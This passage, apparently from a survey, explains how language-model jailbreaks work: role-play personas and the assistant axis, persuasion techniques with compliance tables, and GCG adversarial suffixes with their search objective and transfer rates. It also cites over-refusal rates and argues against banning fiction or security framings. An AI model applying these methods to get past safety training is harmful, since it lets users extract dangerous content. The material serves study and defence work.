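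Their paper deals with base models, but refusals come mostly from later training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to trained chatbots. They propose that training after pre-training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and leaves the model able to simulate the others. As evidence, they note that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for people and characters in the training texts. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found "persona vectors", directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (flattering agreement). Adding such a direction produces the trait. Fine-tuning and system prompts can both shift a model along these directions, so a role-play prompt may do temporarily what harmful fine-tuning does more permanently.

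Marks and colleagues, who published the theory on an Anthropic blog, are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains. It does not explain adversarial suffixes well, because no plausible character would become more willing to help after reading a meaningless string. The researchers suggest that such strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant without replacing the character.

Role-play might also work without any change of character. In a discussion of training, Marks and colleagues observe that a child praised by adults for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully. Similarly, a chatbot could remain the Assistant while writing a villain's lines for a user who has asked for a story. Competing objectives could then explain why it complies, with the instruction to write convincing fiction outweighing the tendency to refuse. The text might be the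 same whether or not the character changes, but measurements of the model's internal activity can help distinguish the two cases.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, made such measurements in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a leviathan, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the model's activity over answers in which it had fully taken on a role, and did the same for answers it gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

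$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{roles}}$$

This is the same calculation that produces the refusal direction, applied to characters instead of requests. The axis also lay close to the main direction along which the roles differed. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were near the other. When the team pushed two base models towards the Assistant's end, the models' self-descriptions shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. This is consistent with the idea that developers build the Assistant out of human characters that a model has already learned.

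The team then tested jailbreaks with 1,100 combinations of persona and question from the collection by Shah and colleagues. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the questions. Pushing the models' activity towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers. In most cases the model still discussed the question but did so harmlessly, and outright refusals became only slightly more common in some models. This would be expected if many of the questions could be answered harmlessly.

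In another experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of the 275 roles and then asked it a harmful question, such as how it would ensure the success of a ransomware attack. The further the model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful behaviour possible, while the new character influences how much of it occurs.

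To hold a model near the Assistant, the team used a method called activation capping. It changes the activity $\mathbf{h}$ only when its component along the axis falls below a minimum $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{a}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \tau,\; 0)$$

with $\mathbf{a}$ scaled to length 1. Take an axis of $(1,0)$ and a minimum of 3. Activity of $(5,2)$ is already above the minimum and stays as it is. Activity of $(1,2)$ is 2 below it, so the method adds 2 along the axis and produces $(3,2)$. The second number, which stands for everything unrelated to the axis, does not change.

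The team applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The character therefore causally affects the answer. But a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful, so either capping doesn't fully restore the Assistant or these prompts also work in some other way. The experiments did not include frontier models, and Qwen's reasoning mode was off.

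Malware requests may affect a model differently from most of the persona prompts in this experiment. Coding conversations stayed within the Assistant's normal range, while conversations about emotional distress or the model's own consciousness drifted away from it. Technical requests could also reverse a drift. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading, and a series of practical how-to questions brought its activity back to the Assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A persona may therefore influence a model less during a long programming task than during a political rant.

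The same findings are less reassuring about professional pretexts. Roles such as researcher, debugger and lawyer lie close to the Assistant's end of the axis. A user who falsely claims to be a penetration tester wants technical help from a competent assistant, which is the character the model already plays. Lu and colleagues did not test this case, but capping would probably do little against it, because there may be no drift to correct.

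A stated purpose can change refusals even without a villainous character. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce fallacies such as personal attacks and changes of subject. When the prompt presented the task as coaching, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. Claude refused nearly all direct requests for personal attacks and almost none of the coaching versions. Refusals varied much less by subject, with average rates between 19.3% and 30.3% across 80 claims. The coaching framing also changed the answers. The models labelled the fallacy in 89.2% to 99.1% of cases, which suits a student better than someone trying to mislead an audience. A drop in refusals can therefore exaggerate how much a user gains from a framing.

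### Known prompts and newer models

Developers can train a model against role-play prompts they already know, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude v1.3. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 also resisted most of the prompts in circulation. Resistance seems to have kept improving since then. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if the answer gave concrete and complete content that met the original request. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. Success was also low on some small models, but only because they could not follow the more complicated prompts and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. These results cover several kinds of jailbreak, so they do not show how much models have improved against role-play specifically.

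Old persona prompts still worked very well on some newer models. Lu and colleagues tested a 2023 collection on three open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, and at least 65.3% of each model's answers were harmful. They ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring of a commercial product. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, DAN prompts still succeeded 31.8% of the time, excluding one task with an unusually high success rate. The paper's tasks concerned physical and other harm, secret words and hidden system prompts, not malware specifically.

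There is less evidence for current commercial chatbots. The GAO's covert test in spring 2026 combined role-playing with other techniques, so it gives no success rate for role-play alone. A famous prompt copied from a forum probably works much less well against a leading product now than it did in 2023. It is harder to say whether these products resist an unfamiliar character or a plausible profession equally well, because training a model to refuse one wording may not make it refuse another.

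### Why banning the framings would not work

If a developer trained its model to refuse any request that involves a fictional character or a claim of security work, many legitimate users would be affected. Novelists write about hackers, teachers stage exercises in which students respond to an attack, and penetration testers describe authorised tests as part of their job. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 came close to such a ban when it refused to do simple sums inside DAN, a known jailbreak prompt. That refusal did little harm, since few people need a jailbreak prompt to do arithmetic.

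A prompt's wording does not reliably distinguish these users from attackers. Shen and colleagues compared the prompts in their collection by meaning and found that most jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. They concluded that this makes jailbreaks hard to detect by meaning alone. Ordinary prompts outnumbered jailbreaks by almost ten to one, even though the team had searched places where people share jailbreaks. A filter that rejected all prompts with similar meanings would therefore mostly block people playing games or writing stories.

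Current models already decline a substantial number of harmless requests that look dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 turned away 23.6% of one set of such requests, with a classifier blocking 17.4% and the model itself refusing another 6.2%. On a different set, written refusals ranged from 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts, depending on the model. A ban on fiction or security role-play would increase these figures by design.

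When a request is framed as fiction or teaching, it often makes more sense to judge it by what the answer would contain than by the framing. A novel needs a believable hacker but seldom a program that runs, so a model can write the scene and leave out the working code. A class can learn how ransomware locks files without receiving a sample. The model then doesn't have to determine whether the user is really a novelist or a teacher, because the answer would give an impostor little practical help.

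Penetration testers are a harder case because they may need the working exploit itself. If a genuine tester and a criminal send the same words, the model's probabilities for its answer, $P(y \mid x)$, are the same for both, because they depend only on the text $x$. Random sampling may give the two users different answers, but it cannot favour the honest one. Adding a job title or a letter of authorisation to the prompt does not solve the problem, because these are also just text, and the model cannot confirm them with the client. The claim of authorised testing in Derner and Batistič's Log4j exchange was just as impossible to check.

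The wording of a request can still make an authorised test more or less likely. Mentioning theft from a named victim, for example, makes it less likely. But if 90 of every 100 people who send a certain prompt are real testers, answering it helps 10 impostors and refusing it turns away 90 professionals. The developer has to choose between these errors based on how much harm the impostors could do and how easily the professionals could get the code elsewhere. To tell the two groups apart, the developer needs information from outside the prompt, such as a verified account or proof of employment.

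## Reverse psychology and persuasion

Reverse psychology relies on a claim about the user's purpose, whereas a false claim to be a penetration tester concerns the user's identity. The user asks what to avoid, what to block or how to correct a mistake, and the answer includes something that a direct request would not have obtained. Suppose parents refuse to tell a child where the birthday presents are. The child then asks which cupboards to stay out of, so as not to spoil the surprise. If the parents name the cupboards, they reveal where the presents are.

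The term has a narrower meaning when applied to people. *From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT* defines it as arguing for the opposite of what one wants so that the listener will do what one wants. With ChatGPT, according to the paper, the technique uses the model's tendency to correct inaccuracies, since refuting a false claim can contain the information the user wanted. In the paper's only example, ChatGPT refused to list websites for downloading pirated films, then listed some after the user reversed the question. The paper gives no success rate and tests no other product, so the example shows only that the technique once produced a list of site names from GPT-3.5.

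### Protective questions and dual use

The model may have mistaken someone who wanted free films for someone who wanted to avoid piracy sites. If so, better recognition of intent would solve the problem. But the model may also have understood the question. Parents and network administrators do ask which piracy sites to block, and the answer is equally useful to a downloader. In that case the information is dual use, and a model that understood people better would still have good reason to give it. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise this difficulty about their own experiments in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. Police may need detailed information about drug smuggling to prevent it, and a smuggler could use the same details to commit the crime.

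Neither a single exchange nor a look inside the model can show which explanation is right, because the model judges the question harmless in both cases and its internal signal for harmfulness should be low. The important question is whether that judgement is correct. It probably is for most protective questions about malware, since the people who ask how to recognise ransomware are mostly its potential victims. Developers can train a model to stop misreading requests, but with a dual-use question they have to choose between helping some attackers and refusing many defenders, as they do with penetration testers.

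The answer to a protective question is often less useful to an attacker than the film example suggests. In that example, the list of piracy sites is itself the forbidden item. Someone who wants malware and gets a list of ransomware's warning signs would still have to write the program and make it run, although knowing what defenders look for might help.

Refusals seem to depend on whether a request is for something usable, such as a script or a procedure, or for an opinion or explanation that exists only as prose. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* draws this distinction and reports that when 265 refused requests for usable content were rewritten as requests for explanations of the same topics, 263 were no longer refused. Because the rewritten requests asked for less, this result doesn't necessarily show that refusals are fragile. When a protective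 wording gets an answer, the safeguard may have worked as its developer intended.

### Measured persuasion

The evidence on ordinary persuasion is much better. Zeng and colleagues collected 40 techniques from social science, including logical appeals, endorsements by experts, and threats. The list includes misrepresentation but nothing called reverse psychology. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using each technique. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

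In the first test, GPT-3.5 received 33,600 rewritten versions of 42 requests, three in each of 14 risk categories. It had refused all 42 in their plain form. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats generally did worse. The categories came from OpenAI's usage policies, which covered the generation of malware, but three requests per category are too few to show much about malware.

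For the second test, the team took 50 requests from a public benchmark and tried up to ten rounds of all 40 techniques on each, stopping at the first success. This eventually worked for at least 92% of the requests on Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure is the share of requests that gave way at least once in as many as 400 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

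$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 400$ independent attempts, a success chance of $p = 0.63\%$ per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success. The real chances varied and were often higher, since three rounds were enough for 88% of the requests to GPT-4. Three rounds produced no successes on Claude 1 or Claude 2.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, used far fewer prompts and sent each one to GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Each prompt asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle and request, the team wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not, which made 28 prompts in total. In the pair for authority, for example, the user mentioned either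 a famous AI developer or a man who knew nothing about AI. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a persuasion principle.

In a follow-up, the same group tested newer models that reason before they answer. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to synthesise six regulated substances. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives compliance with the control prompt first and the persuasive prompt second.

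| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
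| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| All | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

None of these requests concerned malware. The team also chose the six substances because the models neither always refused nor always complied with requests about them, so the result does not show whether persuasion would work on a request that a model always refuses. An earlier pilot with GPT-4o suggests that it might not. In 10 of 49 comparisons the model never complied, with or without persuasion, and in another 12 it always complied with the control prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%, a much smaller gain than with GPT-4o mini.

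The large numbers of conversations can also mislead, because repeating one prompt a thousand times shows precisely how a model responds to that prompt but reveals little about how it would respond to another prompt based on the same principle. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against reading either set of results as a ranking of the principles.

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model argue with another for five turns and persuade it to write essays that it refuses to write when asked directly, such as denials of the Holocaust or of vaccine safety.

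### Whether "psychology" is the right word

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without human experience behind it. In their explanation, people in the training text often defer to experts, return favours and keep to what they have already agreed to, so a model trained to predict that text learns that compliance tends to follow such cues. Training on human preferences then rewards answers that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the pattern. The researchers consider this the most plausible explanation but do not claim to know the cause.

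A simpler possibility is that the added wording makes a request look more like the ordinary ones a model should answer. A question about synthesis that mentions university courses resembles homework, whether or not it also appeals to what other students do. If so, persuasion works mostly by disguising the request, and it could work even if the model had learned nothing about social pressure.

Results from the control prompts in the 2025 study support the disguise explanation. Two of the controls were bare requests, and GPT-4o mini complied with the insult request 18.8% of the time and the lidocaine request 0.7% of the time. The control for liking added praise of humans, not of the model, and the model complied with the lidocaine request 99.9% of the time. The control for social proof told the model that only 8% of other models had agreed to insult the user, which should reduce compliance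 if social proof works, but the model complied 90.4% of the time. In both cases, something in the surrounding text other than the principle under test greatly increased compliance.

Measurements inside models partly support the idea that persuasion works by disguising harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues examined persuasion prompts of the kind that Zeng's team had devised. The model represented some of these requests as harmless, which disguise would explain. It complied with the others even though it still represented them as harmful.

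Meta's Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, missed most of the same persuasion prompts. It flagged between 0% and 17.8% of them, compared with at least 97.8% of the successful prompts with adversarial suffixes. The classifier only labels text, so social pressure probably doesn't explain the misses. It more likely missed the prompts because they read like normal requests.

If models had absorbed human psychology in general, other well-known persuasion techniques should work on them too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested nine commercial models in August 2026 with a technique that relies on people being more likely to grant a smaller request just after refusing a large one. In the original 1975 experiment, compliance rose from 16.7% to 50.0%. The author wrote 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of institution,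 and compared asking them directly with asking them after the model had refused a more extreme version.

Claude Opus 5 behaved much as people do, with compliance rising from 29.3% to 65.8%, and three other Anthropic models also became more willing. But compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about 16 percentage points each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. On refused requests from public benchmarks, which mostly asked for something usable, no model's compliance rose significantly. People are inconsistent too, since an excessive first request can make them less willing. Even so, one human-like tendency shared by all these models can't easily explain their opposite reactions to identical conversations.

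The experiment also complicates the largest effect in the 2026 persuasion study. Commitment prompts, which began with an easier request of the same kind, raised compliance from 47% to 83% across Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. But when the same three models first answered a neutral factual question about an institution, they gave an opinion on it less often, and Haiku's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Agreeing to an earlier request is therefore not enough to raise compliance. Perhaps the models continue the pattern of their earlier answer, giving another synthesis after a synthesis and staying neutral after a neutral fact. A system that continues text would naturally do this, even without a wish to appear consistent.

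Psychology therefore seems useful for choosing which wordings to test but unreliable for predicting what a particular model will do. The parahuman account correctly traces the behaviour to human text, the obvious source of associations between social cues and compliance. But those associations are mixed with many others, and some neutral phrases in the controls had more effect than the persuasion principles.

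Different explanations of why persuasion works suggest different defenses. Zeng and colleagues tried telling models in the system prompt that they were not easily persuaded. On GPT-3.5 this cut the success rate of persuasion from 94% to 12%, but it also cut that of one kind of adversarial suffix from 86% to 0%. Such suffixes are meaningless strings with no argument to resist, so the instruction probably made the model more cautious in general. If persuasion works by disguising a request, another defense is to remove the disguise. The team trained a second model to reduce each prompt to its core request before the chatbot saw it. Success on GPT-4 fell from 92% to 2%, but the chatbot's score on a ten-point helpfulness test also fell, from 8.97 to 6.65. A summary discards context that honest users include for good reason. For example, it might omit that a network administrator wants a list of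 sites in order to block them, which is what makes the request legitimate.

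## Adversarial suffixes and their transfer between models

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a request, which is otherwise unchanged. Most of the string looks like a jumble of words, word fragments and punctuation. A reader can usually guess why a role-play or persuasion prompt might work, because it uses ordinary language, but a suffix gives no such clue. Some suffixes are universal, meaning they work on many different harmful requests. Some also transfer, meaning they work on models they weren't made for. Transfer matters most for commercial chatbots, because searching for a suffix requires access to a model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for these products.

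### Universal triggers

The idea of one attack for every input comes from image recognition. Researchers had typically designed each attack for one picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single pattern of almost invisible changes that was very likely to make a classifier mislabel any natural image. Such patterns also worked well on other neural networks.

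*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. It defined a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens that causes a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Language models had no trained refusals at the time, so the team attacked other tasks. Three words placed before film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text whatever the user typed after it.

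There was an explanation for why some of these triggers worked. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single negative word to the start of the second sentence made the model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. The model had learned a shortcut from its training data, where such words tended to appear in contradictions.

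Early results on transfer were uneven. Wallace and colleagues reported some transfer in every task, and a trigger made on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a version three times as large. But in reading comprehension, a trigger that forced a chosen wrong answer to 48.3% of "who" questions on one model did so for only 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% on three others. The model with the 4.2% rate was not generally robust, since a trigger for "why" questions succeeded on it 49.7% of the time, compared with 31.6% on the model the trigger was made for.

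### Searching for an agreeable opening

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adapted this kind of search to chatbots that refuse. They searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it. A model that has begun this way is likely to continue, which fits Qi and colleagues' later finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Targeting one exact harmful answer would have been too narrow, because a request usually has many possible answers and the resulting suffix would suit only that request.

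If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $a$ the agreeable opening, the aim is to find

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s} \; P(a \mid x, s)$$

which is the suffix that makes the opening most probable. For a universal suffix, the search keeps $s$ the same and combines this score over many requests. To encourage transfer, it also combines scores from several models.

The number of possible strings makes this hard. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ strings of only ten tokens. The program also can't adjust text gradually, as it could the brightness of a pixel, because nothing lies halfway between two words. The model's gradients help with both problems. A gradient measures how the probability of the opening would change if the numbers that represent the input changed slightly. The program uses this to estimate which replacement tokens would help most. The estimates are rough,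 so it tries some of the promising replacements on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. Zou and colleagues call the method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG.

The search scores a suffix only by how probable it makes the opening, so the suffix doesn't have to make sense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) traces the nonsensical phrases in the 2019 work to an algorithm that updates each token separately. GCG also replaces one token at a time, and a fragment can stay in the string because of its effect on the model even if it doesn't form a phrase with the tokens around it.

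A single suffix often worked for many requests on the model used to find it. Zou and colleagues made a suffix using 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna 7B and, in a separate run, on 84% with Llama 2 7B. An answer counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, so these figures do not measure whether the answers were useful.

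### What a suffix does inside the model

Suffixes differ greatly in how many harmful requests they work on. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

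To find out why, the team traced information from the suffix to the rest of the prompt. The last tokens before the answer are the end-of-turn markers where Zhao and colleagues had found a signal for refusal. These markers receive information about the earlier text through attention, in which each token's vector takes weighted contributions from the tokens before it. Information only flows forwards, so a suffix can influence only what later tokens receive, not how the model processes the request before it.

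The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking attention to the markers made almost all the attacks fail, while blocking attention to the agreeable opening only occasionally did. They also took 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request, one with a successful attack and one with a failed attack. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful prompt into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

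A suffix also seems to do more than produce an agreeable opening. When the researchers supplied such an opening themselves and again blocked the path to the markers, for most suffixes more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. This may help explain why Qi and colleagues' extra training protected models less well against suffixes than against supplied openings.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last marker with a dominance score:

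$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{y}_T \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is everything that attention adds to the last marker in one layer, and $\mathbf{y}_T$ is the part from a group of tokens $T$. Suppose a request contributes $(1,1)$ and a suffix contributes $(3,-1)$, with nothing else in the prompt. The total is $(4,0)$, with a squared length of 16. The request's score is $4/16 = 0.25$ and the suffix's is $12/16 = 0.75$.

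In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written jailbreaks. The request's contribution almost disappeared. The paper calls this "hijacking". Hijacking could explain why Zhao and colleagues found that, in most suffix jailbreaks, the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. The model has processed the request, but little of that information reaches the tokens just before the answer.

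More universal suffixes tended to dominate more strongly. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in the layer the team examined most closely. The relationship also appeared among attempts that ended in refusal, so it is not simply a side effect of successful jailbreaks. The correlation is moderate, and some suffixes that dominated strongly were presumably not very universal, but the most universal ones consistently had unusually high dominance scores.

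If domination causes the jailbreak, weakening it should bring refusals back. The team therefore selected the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the markers and reduced them to a tenth of their size. This can be done without knowing whether a prompt contains a suffix. On a set of 1,500 suffix prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% for Gemma 2, to 16.3% for Qwen 2.5 and to 23.7% for Llama 3.1. Scores fell by no more than one percentage point on a general-knowledge test and by no more than 2.2 on a test of ordinary instructions. However, most of the analysis comes from a model with 2 billion parameters. The test also used existing suffixes, so it does not show whether a new search against the protected model would find ones that work.

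### Suffix push and orthogonal shift

Ball and colleagues related suffixes to the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activity on harmful and on harmless requests. They studied four open models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They ran the GCG search 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, with different random starting conditions, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model.

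They measured two effects of each suffix. The suffix push is the amount by which it lowers the dot product between the model's activity and the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity for the request alone and $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the activity for the request with the suffix. The orthogonal shift is the size of the change at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. If $\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along $\mathbf{r}$, then

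$$\delta^{\perp} = \big\| \big(\mathbf{x}_s - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{x}_s)\big) - \big(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}(\mathbf{x})\big) \big\|$$

The earlier two-number model shows the difference. Its refusal direction was $(3,0)$, and a request for a keylogger produced the activity $(4,2)$. Suppose a suffix moves this activity to $(1.5,3)$. The dot product falls from 12 to $1.5 \times 3 + 3 \times 0 = 4.5$, so the push is $12 - 4.5 = 7.5$. The second number, which doesn't affect refusal here, rises from 2 to 3, so the orthogonal shift is 1. The suffix therefore brings the keylogger request's dot product close to 3, the average for harmless requests in this model, although the request is still for the same program.

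The team next paired each suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 pairs per model. They fitted a statistical model to predict jailbreak success from the request's refusal connectivity (its dot product before any suffix is added), the push and the orthogonal shift. In the table, a positive number means that higher values of that predictor go with more jailbreaks.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
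|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. For Llama 3.2, such a rise in the push multiplies the odds by about $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$. The push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal connectivity mattered more. Vicuna sometimes answers harmful requests without any suffix, so in those cases there is little refusal for a suffix to overcome. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive in two models and negative in the other two.

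Together these measurements explained between 50% and 69% of the variation in success for Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, but only 19% for Llama 3.2, the model on which suffixes worked least often. The evidence that the measured properties cause success is weaker than these figures suggest. Rewording requests in ways that changed their refusal connectivity shifted success in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

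A suffix made for one malware request may work little better on similar requests than on unrelated ones. Similarity of meaning between requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in how well suffixes transferred in any of the four models, and a suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for while succeeding on others. This makes sense if suffixes mainly act on refusal in general, and it fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a successful suffix leaves little of the request's own influence on the last marker.

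These results mostly concern one model at a time. Ball and colleagues use the term "intra-model transfer" for what is called universality here, a suffix's success on a new request. They also tested transfer between models, using Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. So few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama 3.2 that none of the measurements significantly predicted success. A stronger push did predict success for Llama 3.2's suffixes on Qwen, so the two models seem to share at least some of the mechanism.

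Overcoming a more resistant model may require a stronger suffix, which then also works on weaker models. *Snare* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports a similar finding that, of three open models used to make suffixes, Llama 3 8B produced those that transferred best to models with other designs. Qwen may also be easier to jailbreak, whatever the source of the suffix.

### How well suffixes transfer

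The belief that suffixes transfer to almost any model comes largely from the 2023 experiments. Zou and colleagues made suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new harmful requests, which covered cybercrime among many other subjects. They found the following success rates:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
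| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if at least one suffix worked on it, which is the most favourable way to present the results. For PaLM 2, the team also generated eight answers per request and counted a request as successful if any one was harmful. Still, the rates are much higher than for the requests alone, and a suffix made without any access to GPT-3.5 worked on it almost half the time.

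Even in this table, transfer was far from universal, and Claude 2 was almost unaffected. The researchers suggest that rates for GPT models may have been high because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Results from open models can also exaggerate a suffix's effect. Pythia 12B, for example, complied almost every time, but it did so equally often when the prompt just told it to start with an agreeable phrase.

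Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. "Universal" in the title means working across models rather than across requests. They repeated the search on the same three groups of open models that Zou's team used, made three suffixes for each group and measured how much each suffix increased harmful answers. The average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B, even though the test used the same requests as the search, which should have made it easy. Some suffixes did transfer to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, two models with weaker safety training.

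The team then made suffixes directly on the resistant models. These didn't transfer reliably either, which counts against a general rule that searching on a more resistant model gives better transfer. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family. Many suffixes hardly worked even on the models they were made on. Those made on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

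Meade and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to training. The resistant models had gone through RLHF or a related method. Suffix searches were faster, and produced harmful answers more often, on models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning. Yet one such model, a base Llama 2 that the team trained on answers from Llama 2's chat version, gave harmful answers to an average of only 0.2% of plain requests across five benchmarks. A high refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model will react to a suffix.

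Meade and colleagues found transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4, and they describe their findings as compatible with the original 2023 figures. They reject only the generalisation from those figures to models as a whole. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), and describes the observed transfer as "poor and inconsistent". Commercial models may also have changed in the meantime, because Zou's team had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

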